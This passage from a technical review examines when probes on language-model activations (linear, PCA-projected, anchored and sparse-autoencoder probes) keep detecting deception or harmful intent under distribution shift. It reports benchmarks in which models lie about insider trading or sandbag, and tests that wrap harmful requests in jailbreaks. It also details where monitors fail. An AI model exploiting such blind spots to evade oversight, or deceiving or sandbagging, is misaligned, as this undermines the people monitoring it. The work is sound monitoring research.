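The number of examples now grows with 1/(r²ε²). The argument is that h and f* can disagree on a source example only if one of them is wrong, so they seldom disagree on the source data. Disagreement is at most 1/r times as frequent in the target data as in the source data (unless it is rarer than ε), and f* makes few errors on the target data.

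This bound can be too loose to be useful in the case that matters for monitors. In the earlier example, a shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source data and 50% in the target data, while a true signal agrees 80% of the time in both. The best one-feature rule on the source data uses the shortcut, so opt is 0.05. The true signal has the lowest combined error, 0.20 in each distribution, so λ is 0.40. The two signals differ on 23% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so r is 0.46. The bound on the target error is then 0.45/0.46 + ε, or about 98%, which is valid but far above the actual error of 50%.

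### Directions instead of coordinates

Aaronson and colleagues remove the dependence on a list of features by extending the theorem to rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows and g is a rule on k numbers. They call such a rule a subspace junta, and it depends on k directions in the input space instead of k coordinates. A is now the subspace spanned by the directions of both the learned rule and the true rule. The guarantee holds if the source and target data have the same distribution when projected onto A, however much they differ in directions orthogonal to A.

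Every linear probe has this form with k = 1, because its score depends only on w · x. The same guarantee can therefore apply to a raw probe without any compression. If the true rule is also linear, with direction w*, the raw probe transfers whenever the joint distribution of w · x and w* · x stays the same.

Compression can still reduce the number of examples needed, but only if the developer fixes the directions before looking at the labels. A linear rule on k freely chosen directions is a linear rule on all n coordinates, with a VC dimension of n + 1. For more complicated rules built from polynomials, Aaronson and colleagues' bound on the VC dimension grows with k × n, which is 81,920 for 20 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. For linear rules on 20 directions fixed in advance, such as the leading principal components, the VC dimension is 21. But the true rule may not lie in those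 directions. An experiment on choosing principal components can test this.

### Older bounds for changed data

Earlier theory compared the two distributions as wholes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule h in a class H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(D, D′) + λ

where λ is again the lowest sum of source and target error, now over all of H. To find the divergence d, take any two rules in H, measure how often they disagree in the source and in the target, and note the difference. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2.

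The red pixel makes this bound useless. The rules x and x ⊕ y agree on every training photograph and disagree on every new one, so d = 2 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The bound has to cover every pair of rules in the class, including rules that nobody would learn. Aaronson and colleagues' guarantee depends only on the learned rule and the true one, so it still holds for a classifier that ignores the pixel.

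The older bound has a practical advantage, because developers can estimate its divergence without labelled target data. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. But the estimate needs a great deal of data. For linear probes on 4,096 dimensions, with 100,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 4, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Aaronson and colleagues' condition can be only partly checked. A developer can compare source and target on the latents that the probe reads, but not on those that the true rule uses, because the true rule is unknown.

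In the older bound, restricting probes to fewer latents or directions cannot raise the divergence, because there are fewer pairs of rules to compare. It also cannot lower λ, because there are fewer candidates for the best joint rule. Compression improves the bound if it lowers the divergence by more than it raises λ and the source error combined.

Even if harm means the same thing everywhere, a rule may fail to transfer without these conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why. In its simplest example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The source data contain only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target data only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. A single labelling rule covers both, because no point occurs in both, and no interval of the line separates the two distributions. A threshold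 that fits the source data is still wrong on almost all the target data.

They prove that an unchanged labelling rule does not guarantee transfer if only the divergence or only λ is small. This holds for every learning algorithm without labelled target data. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target does not solve the problem. It cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one of their examples, but raises it from nearly zero to 100% in another, where the target labels are flipped.

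### Twenty latents against 4,096 coordinates

Suppose a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B can use any 20 of 131,072 latents, where 131,072 is about the number in the larger SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024). Aaronson and colleagues bound the VC dimension of k-sparse rules by 4d + 10k ln n. With d = 21, k = 20 and n = 131,072, the bound is 84 + 2,357 = 2,441. A dense linear probe on the 4,096 raw coordinates has a VC dimension of exactly 4,097, so with these constants the bound for the sparse probe is only about 40% lower.

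That comparison sets a loose upper bound against an exact value. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove tighter limits for linear rules without a constant term. The VC dimension lies between k log₂(2n/k) and 2k log₂(en/k), which for the same probe is between 274 and 565. The dense probe's is then 4,096, or roughly 7 to 15 times as large. The advantage disappears as k grows. Somewhere between about 190 and 445 latents, the sparse probe becomes the more flexible of the two, because it has so many latents to choose from. (These limits treat the latents as free to take any values, whereas an SAE computes them all from the same 4,096 numbers.)

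A smaller VC dimension means fewer examples are enough in the worst case, but it doesn't show that a dense probe will do badly. The usual penalty on large weights makes a dense probe less flexible in practice than its VC dimension suggests. Aaronson and colleagues list the role of margins, the distance between a linear boundary and the nearest examples, as an open problem. Because C is unspecified, a developer also can't use the theorem to calculate how many messages to label.

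With noisy labels, the guarantee also requires finding the sparse rule that performs best on the training data. There are about 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 20 latents from 131,072, which is too many to try. Abramovich and Grinshtein show that a penalised form of logistic regression called Slope achieves the best possible rate without this search, but only under further conditions on the features. Ranking latents one at a time, a common shortcut, has no such guarantee.

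When its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees more than a good AUROC, because it applies to the rule together with its threshold. It is still useful when harm is much rarer in use than in training. Suppose half the training messages are harmful, and the relevant latents have the same joint distribution within each class in training and in use. The theorem then applies to a hypothetical target in which half the messages are harmful. If the error on that target is at most 1%, the monitor misses at most 2% of harmful messages and raises false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. These two rates stay the same however rare harm is.

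*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses SAE latents to bound the error of a language model itself. Its complexity measure is P log(em/P), where m is the size of the dictionary and P is the number of latents active anywhere in a calibration dataset. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 13.60 bits per token on new English text, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The measured loss was about 6.4 bits per token, and nearly half of the bound came from the complexity term.

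This is weak evidence that sparsity explains generalisation. Of the 16,384 latents, 16,001 counted as active, so counting only the active ones barely reduced the total. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a tighter bound on the frozen model without any SAE. With their 70,000 test sequences, the margin in that bound would be about a tenth of a bit. Their guarantee also assumes that new text comes from the same distribution.

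They propose using the number of latents active on a token as a warning sign of unfamiliar input. For Gemma-2B, the mean rose from 60 on English text to 78 on random tokens, with a maximum of 3,840. On code, which is a more natural change, the mean rose only to 64, well within the ordinary variation between English tokens.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate their theory with census data rather than activations. They trained logistic regression to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. The data covered 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans and had 711 columns, including 287 from the standard feature set for this task. An L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, controlled how many columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, at five penalty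 strengths.

| Columns used (mean of five runs) | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and fell by nearly ten points when the model used almost all of them, while accuracy on held-out Californians barely changed. Around the peak, the model also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the states. The theory would predict this pattern, but Aaronson and colleagues call it an association because they compared columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions and includes the unknown features of the true rule.

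The benefit of strong sparsity was also small. A developer who chose the penalty by accuracy in California would have used 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points in Texas compared with the best setting. The large loss came only when the penalty was close to zero. An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it leaves in place, and the experiment did not compare it with a penalty that shrinks weights without removing columns, so smaller weights may account for part of the gain.

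### How a monitor can fall outside the guarantee

A sparse probe loses the guarantee if it uses a shortcut latent, such as one that encodes the source of a text, and that latent's relation to the other relevant latents changes. A developer can check for this by comparing the distribution of the 20 chosen latents in the training data and in unlabelled traffic. A large difference is a reason for suspicion, but the probe may still fail without one, because a latent can be equally common in both datasets and still have lost its connection with harm.

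The guarantee also fails if no small set of latents captures the concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows, for a linear autoencoder, that accurate reconstruction does not ensure such a set exists. Let W be the decoder, with perpendicular columns of length one, and let Q be any rotation. Since WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, the decoders W and WQ reconstruct every activation identically. But the rotation can spread the signal from one latent over several. A probe that reads all the latents can compensate for this exactly, while a probe that reads only one cannot.

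Goodman's problem arises again here, because two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well but make different rules simple. Training an SAE for sparsity favours some dictionaries over others, but not necessarily one that isolates harmful intent. If the concept is spread over hundreds of latents, a 20-latent probe has a high opt, and allowing more latents increases the number of examples needed, which cancels the saving from sparsity.

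Finally, the theorem treats the features as part of the input, but an encoder computes a monitor's latents. On unfamiliar text, the encoder may represent the same harmful request with different latents. A rule that was right for the old latents can then be wrong for the new ones, and if no sparse rule works for both, λ is large. New combinations of familiar concepts are a particular risk. If the learned and true rules together depend on two latents that never occurred together in training, the weight ratio for that pairing is zero. Even a rule that uses only one latent can fail if another concept changes how the encoder computes that latent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test SAEs on withheld combinations to find out whether the dictionary, the encoder or both cause these failures.

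## Projecting activations onto a few directions

A probe limited to 20 fixed directions needs far fewer training examples than one that can use all 4,096 coordinates, but it works only if those directions contain the signal. The directions are usually the leading principal components (PCs) of the source activations. When only the inputs shift, projecting onto these PCs can remove much of a probe's error on target data. But in the most direct test on deception detection, the leading PCs did not help on the two hard datasets, whereas other PCs did.

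### A probe on principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, start with one vector x per response, the average of the activations over its tokens. From each coordinate they subtract its mean m in the source data, and they divide the result by its standard deviation d there, so that a few coordinates with large values don't dominate. They compute the PCs of these standardised source activations and keep k of them as the columns of a matrix V. Logistic regression then learns k weights and a constant from the labelled source data:

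x̃ = (x − m) / d

z = Vᵀx̃

p = σ(w · z + b)

Target activations go through the same formulas, with m, d, V, w and b kept at their source values. Recomputing m and d on the target data would require a batch of target inputs and could erase signal. Suppose half of the source responses are deceptive but almost none of the target responses are. Subtracting the target mean would then move the honest responses to the middle of the scale, where the probe's decision boundary is.

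Because w · z equals (Vw) · x̃, the result is still a linear probe on the full activation, and a raw probe could have learned the same weights. Projection only rules out weights that point outside the chosen directions, so any gain comes from what it stops the probe from learning. (Deleting a few unwanted directions, as Fomin did with those that identify the dataset, is also a projection.)

### When dropping a direction pays

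Linear regression shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose the quantity to predict is

y = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + noise

where zᵢ is the position along the i-th source PC, the true weights θᵢ are the same in the source and target data, and the noise has variance v. Let sᵢ be the variance along direction i in the source data and tᵢ the variance in the target data, measured around the source mean.

PCs are uncorrelated in the source data, so least squares estimates each weight almost independently of the others. With n examples, and n much larger than the number of directions, the estimate of θᵢ has a variance of about v / (n sᵢ). It is imprecise when the source data barely vary along that direction. The input's position multiplies any error in the weight, so the expected squared errors on target data are

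keep: tᵢ v / (n sᵢ)

drop: tᵢ θᵢ²

Dropping the direction gives a lower error when θᵢ² < v / (n sᵢ). The target variance tᵢ cancels out of this comparison, so a shift in the inputs can change the size of the difference in error but not which choice is better. On source data, sᵢ replaces tᵢ, and the error is v/n if the direction is kept and sᵢθᵢ² if it is dropped.

With n = 1,000, v = 1, a source variance of 0.01 and a target variance of 1, dropping the weight gives a lower error than keeping it when the true weight is below about 0.32. The table gives the errors for one weight below that limit and one above it. Its last row is for ridge regression, which shrinks the weight instead of keeping or dropping it.

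| Treatment of the direction | Target error, weight 0.1 | Target error, weight 0.5 | Source error, weight 0.1 | Source error, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Drop | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Shrink by half | 0.0275 | 0.0875 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |

These effects would be hard to detect on held-out source data, because the noise alone contributes an error of 1. For the weight of 0.5, the total error is 1.001 if the developer keeps the direction and 1.0025 if they drop it. With 1,000 test examples, the sampling error of that 0.0015 difference is about 0.004, more than twice as large. On the target data, the same choice changes the error by 0.15.

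Dropping many directions with small weights can cause more error than keeping them if a shift moves them together. With 100 such directions, each with a weight of 0.1, keeping them all adds about 10 to the squared error on the target data, and dropping them all adds 1 if they vary independently there. If they all rise and fall together, dropping them adds 100, because the missing contributions add up before squaring. Keeping them still adds about 10, because the errors in the estimated weights are independent and partly cancel.

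The calculation covers noise but not shortcuts, because it assumes that the true weights stay the same. If a direction has weight θ in the source data and 0 in the target data, keeping it adds at least tᵢθ² to the target error and dropping it adds nothing, whatever its source variance. Ranking directions by variance therefore does not protect against a shortcut with a large variance.

### Truncation against ridge regularisation

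Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus κ times the sum of the squared weights. Many probes already penalise large weights, and ridge regression does the same for linear regression, so it is a natural baseline for projection. In PC coordinates, it multiplies each least-squares weight by sᵢ / (sᵢ + κ), which barely changes the weights on high-variance directions but shrinks those on low-variance directions towards zero. In the example, κ = 0.01 halves the weight. When the true weight is 0.1, this is worse than dropping the direction, but when it is 0.5, halving is better than either dropping the direction or keeping its full least-squares weight.

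Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (*A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, 2011) compared truncation with ridge regression without a shift. For truncation, they ran ordinary least squares on only the PCs whose variance was at least κ. They proved that truncation has at most four times the error of ridge regression with penalty κ, while ridge can be worse than truncation by any factor. Ridge does badly when one strong direction carries the signal and many slightly weaker ones carry only noise, because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the signal. They compared the errors one direction at a time, and a shift in the inputs multiplies both methods' errors for a direction by the same tᵢ/sᵢ. The factor-of-four bound therefore still holds under the shift, as long as the PCs stay uncorrelated in the target data.

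A shift can make ridge's disadvantage much larger. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a case with a few "major" directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and roughly √n "minor" directions, each with variance roughly 1/√n. In the target data, every direction has variance 1. With a small penalty, each minor direction contributes an error of roughly v/√n on the target, so together they add a constant error that more data does not reduce. A larger penalty lowers their total contribution to roughly v/(nκ²) but adds an error of roughly κ² times the squared true weights in the major directions. The best compromise is κ² ≈ 1/√n, where the total error falls no faster than 1/√n, and the paper proves that no positive penalty can beat this rate.

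Principal component regression, which runs least squares on the leading PCs only, reaches an error rate of 1/n in the same case. Leaving out constants, 10,000 examples give an error of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The theorem behind this rate assumes that the minor directions carry no signal. It also requires an accurate estimate of the major directions from the source data, so their variances must be clearly larger than those of the minor directions. Tang and colleagues show that if the target data vary little in the minor directions, ridge learns as fast as it would without a shift, under suitable conditions.

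Developers can't always fix ridge regression by tuning its penalty on source data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that if the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the best penalty is positive and does not depend on the target's covariance. But when the true weights are fixed and there are more features than examples, a shift in the inputs can make the best penalty negative.

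Truncation and ridge both rely on the signal having a large variance, which it often does not. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) applied both methods to three datasets, choosing penalties and component counts by cross-validation. The twelfth component mattered most in a synthetic dataset, and the seventh and ninth appeared important in a real one, but both methods shrank all three nearly to zero. Partial least squares, which uses the labels to construct its directions, could find important low-variance components.

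### Deception probes on selected components

Yoo and Skapars tested projection on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their source data were 371 responses from roleplayed scenarios that offered an opportunity to lie. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and removing the ambiguous ones left 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples. A raw probe therefore had 4,096 weights to fit to 231 examples, regularized only by a penalty on large weights.

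The evaluation used three target datasets. In Insider Trading Report, a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit that it used insider information. In Insider Trading Confirm, a model that has already hidden its use of insider information is asked to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, a model has instructions to underperform on some tasks. The raw probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

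Probes trained on labelled target data, projected onto only the 100 leading PCs of the source data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on the three datasets. The 100 PCs therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three, and the source-trained probe had learned the wrong direction.

They then looked for a subset of the 100 PCs on which a source-trained probe would transfer. A greedy search began with no PCs and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe was always trained on source data and was scored on target examples that the search had not used. The search selected an average of 15 PCs for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

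| Probe | Uses target labels | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, trained on source | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 PCs chosen by a language model, trained on source | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| PCs chosen by greedy search, trained on source | Yes, to choose PCs | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 PCs, trained on target | Yes, to train | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy result shows that good subsets exist, but a developer without target labels can't use greedy selection to find them. Training directly on labeled target data gave a higher AUROC.

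Choosing the same number of PCs by variance matched the greedy search on Confirm, the easy dataset, but fell far behind on the other two. When the search used the whole Report dataset, only two of the 13 PCs it chose were among the 13 with the highest variance, and most of the others ranked between 25th and 97th. The source probe relied most on the 7th, 8th, 11th, 12th and 4th PCs, and a probe limited to the PCs with the largest source weights transferred no better than the raw probe. Transfer on these datasets apparently suffered more from shortcuts in high-variance directions, which truncation by variance keeps, than from noise in low-variance ones.

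Choosing the PCs that best separated the target classes did not work reliably either. It did well on Report, but on Sandbagging the source-trained probe was worse than chance. To transfer, a PC has to separate honest from deceptive responses in the same direction in both datasets. A PC can separate them well in both but in opposite directions, and a weight learned from the source then has the wrong sign on the target.

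Yoo and Skapars' method without target data relies on descriptions of the PCs. For each PC, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings, giving surface cues low scores. No PC scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. The model described one of these as contrasting denying or deflecting with providing details. A PC that contrasted medical and leave-related language with project language scored 3, although the greedy search had chosen it for two of the targets.

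A probe on the 19 PCs closed 78% of the gap between the raw probe and the greedy result on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. It beat a probe on the 19 highest-variance PCs by wide margins on both datasets. It also beat a probe on the 81 rejected PCs on both of these and on Confirm, where most of the methods did about equally well. So the gain did not come just from having fewer inputs, although random sets of 19 PCs would have been a useful further control.

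This single experiment used one model and one small source dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the PCs to check that they represent the contrasts in their descriptions. All the probes had the same penalty on large weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain a better-tuned raw probe would have achieved. The target data also excluded ambiguous responses (46% of Report and 38% of Sandbagging), but a deployed monitor has to score every response. The results are AUROCs, so they do not show whether an alarm threshold set on roleplayed deception would work for insider trading.

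### Truth subspaces

An earlier attempt to find transferable directions relied on contrasts in the training data. Probes trained to separate true from false affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", often failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a two-dimensional subspace. In simplified form, their account is that

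x ≈ m + c g + c e h

where c is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and e is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general, and h represents truth with a sign that negation flips.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + h. If g and h are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement is proportional to c(‖g‖² − ‖h‖²), so when h is longer than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to estimate g separately. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built this way, though trained on simple factual statements, detected 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

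Later tests qualified the claim of universality. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained ordinary probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak standard, but the differences between types of probe also became negligible in the more capable models, which suggests that probes on those models need no special method to handle negation.

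The layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, h accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers g accounted for the larger share. This fits the formula and suggests that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing. Even in the best layers, truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts and failed when the model had to count or calculate.

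For a monitor, failures on new kinds of lie are more worrying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical claims. The probes transferred well between these types but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the user had asked for false statements, which made a true statement the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Each domain was in the training set, so this result doesn't test the probe on unfamiliar data, but it shows that a general direction existed and that training on one domain had not found it. Yoo and Skapars' greedy search supports the same conclusion.

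Ying and colleagues could also account for the transfer between domains. For two probes with weights a and b, they computed

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the target activations. This is the cosine of the angle between the probes, adjusted so that directions in which the target data barely vary count for little. It predicted 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, and the ordinary cosine predicted 56%. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the difference between two raw probes can lie where it has no effect. The measure requires a probe trained on the target, however, so it explains a failure and cannot predict one without target labels.

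General truth directions can still be robust to some changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reproduced Bürger and colleagues' direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 even when the model was instructed to deceive.

### Describing an activation by its distance to examples

Another way to choose directions is to take them from examples. A relative representation replaces an activation's coordinates with its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between the activation u and each anchor's activation aⱼ:

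rⱼ = arccos( u · aⱼ / (‖u‖ ‖aⱼ‖) )

In the main version, u is the activations from all layers concatenated into one long vector. With 300 anchors, the probe's inputs are the 300 angles between u and the anchors. These angles depend only on the part of u in the anchors' span, divided by u's length, so the method is close to a projection onto at most 300 directions, but it also discards u's length.

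Rotating all of a model's activations in the same way does not change the angles. So if two models arrange the same examples similarly but in different coordinates, a probe trained on one model's angles can work on the other's. The developer only has to run the anchors through the new model and does not need labels. Ordinary probes performed at about chance when transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although both models have the same number of layers and coordinates.

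Bakker and Louizos tested probes under changes of dataset, changes of model, and both together. In the trivia tests, the probe predicts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from activations just before the model answers. In the mathematics test, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right. It is trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level ones. In the safety tests, it predicts whether the Llama Guard model would classify a response as unsafe. The prompts come from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets. The last column of the table is for a developer who has probes from several models and uses the one that transfers best.

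| Change of data | Raw probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between trivia datasets (average) | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| MATH to GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| BeaverTails to Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat to BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

On trivia and mathematics, the anchored probe did better on new data from a different model than the raw probe did on new data from the model it was trained on. On the safety data, which most resemble what a monitor would see, anchoring made no difference on average when the model stayed the same.

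Much of the trivia gain comes from the anchors, not just from using all layers. When probes were trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested on the science questions of SciQ, AUROC was 0.749 for a raw probe on one layer, 0.853 for an anchored probe on one layer and 0.880 for an anchored probe on all layers. But the raw trivia probes had a fixed penalty on their weights and at most 600 training examples, so a stronger penalty might have produced some of the same gain.

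Anchored probes were also somewhat less sensitive to wording. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer fell by 11.1 points for raw probes, 8.1 for anchored probes on the same model and 1.1 for anchored probes transferred from another model. One explanation is that a feature has to be fairly general to transfer between models, but Bakker and Louizos call this tentative because they tried only a few prompts.

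Some transfers failed completely. Probes for mathematical correctness trained on other models had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. On TruthfulQA, probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, whose own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on those questions, and across the trivia tests, transfer to models that answered poorly was much weaker. In both cases, the target model's activations contained the information, but probes trained on other models did not extract it.

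The safety probes were also weak at low false-positive rates. At a 10% false-positive rate, moving to a new model without changing the data reduced recall from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat. When the data also changed from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, recall was only 25% in a version that averaged each anchor's activations over the model's response. Toxic-chat contains real conversations, which lay further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts lay from the Toxic-chat anchors. Drawing half the anchors from each collection, without labels, raised recall to 36% but lowered the average AUROC over the two directions of transfer from 0.750 to 0.704.

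## Sparse autoencoder features compared with raw activations

Yoo and Skapars had only 100 candidate directions, computed from a few hundred responses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers many thousands, learned from a large body of general text before anyone decides what the monitor should detect. If a few of them represented harmful intent or deception in general, a probe limited to those few should transfer well. Researchers have tested this on harmful requests, unanswerable questions, lies and more than a hundred other tasks, and a probe trained on raw activations usually did as well or better.

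### Encoder, sparsifying step and decoder

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into latents z = f(a), where a = Wx + c are the pre-activations and f is the sparsifying step. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors. Early SAEs used a ReLU for f, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their training loss was

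‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

This design makes it hard to remove noise without also shrinking real signals. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1.2 when its concept is present and drifts as high as 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU can remove the drift only if training lowers c by 0.5, and the latent's value for the concept itself then falls to 0.7. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solve this with the JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ:

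zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A threshold of 0.5 sets the drift to zero and leaves 1.2 unchanged. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its size. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given example, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using examples whose pre-activations are very close to the threshold. Their formula implies that a threshold settles where activating a borderline latent reduces the squared error by about λ.

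*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a TopK design, which needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the K largest pre-activations. The main loss is the squared error alone. Large SAEs tend to accumulate latents that never become active, and these made up as much as 90% of the total in some of the paper's tests. With countermeasures, the share was 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

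None of these losses uses labels, so faint evidence of harm can end up in the reconstruction error. Even very large SAEs discard a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Choosing k latents for a probe

A k-sparse probe reads only k of the latents. (This k is unrelated to the K in TopK, which counts the latents active on one token.) The usual way to choose them is to compute, for each latent,

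Δᵢ = | mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples |

and keep the k latents with the largest differences. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each.

This ranking takes little compute, but it is crude because it favours latents with large values. For example, a latent that equals 10 on a tenth of the positive examples and zero everywhere else has a difference of 1. It ranks above a latent that equals 0.5 on every positive example and zero on every negative one, which separates the classes perfectly but has a difference of only 0.5.

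The main alternative is to fit logistic regression to all the latents with an L1 penalty on the weights, adjusting the penalty until only about k weights are nonzero. The researcher then refits the probe on those k or so latents without the penalty. Because this method fits all the latents together, it can leave out one that duplicates another. Smith and colleagues tried both methods and got similar results.

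Results from Gao and colleagues gave some reason to expect latents to work well. On 61 simple tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, the best single latent predicted the label much better than the best single coordinate of the raw activation. But a raw probe combines thousands of coordinates, so this comparison doesn't show that latents beat raw probes.

Smith and colleagues also assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple logical expression built from concepts such as danger, violence and the typical language of jailbreaks, and that an SAE would give each concept its own latent or a small cluster of latents. A sparse probe could then express the true rule with little capacity to fit anything else. In the terms of Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, they expected the true rule to be k-sparse in the SAE's dictionary.

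### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of this idea on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model would refuse it. The source data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The target data combined more harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic from another benchmark, and an internal collection of chats.

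The team also added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, using four kinds in the source data and two others in the target data. When jailbreaks varied in strength, they put the weaker ones in the source data to make transfer harder. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones without deleting the harmful text. In the source data, some prompts asked how many words a harmful request contained, and others listed it among several instructions and told the model to ignore it. In the target data, prompts asked the model to repeat the request in capitals or give synonyms for its key words. A probe that only detected dangerous vocabulary would therefore misclassify these prompts. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 held-out source examples and 3,850 target examples.

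The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the held-out source data and 0.999 on the target data. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. With around 20 latents, sparse probes classified the training data and the held-out source data almost perfectly, but they did clearly worse on the target data.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. The team suspected that the SAEs therefore lacked latents for chat features. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half of the gap to the probe on raw activations, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, made no clear difference.

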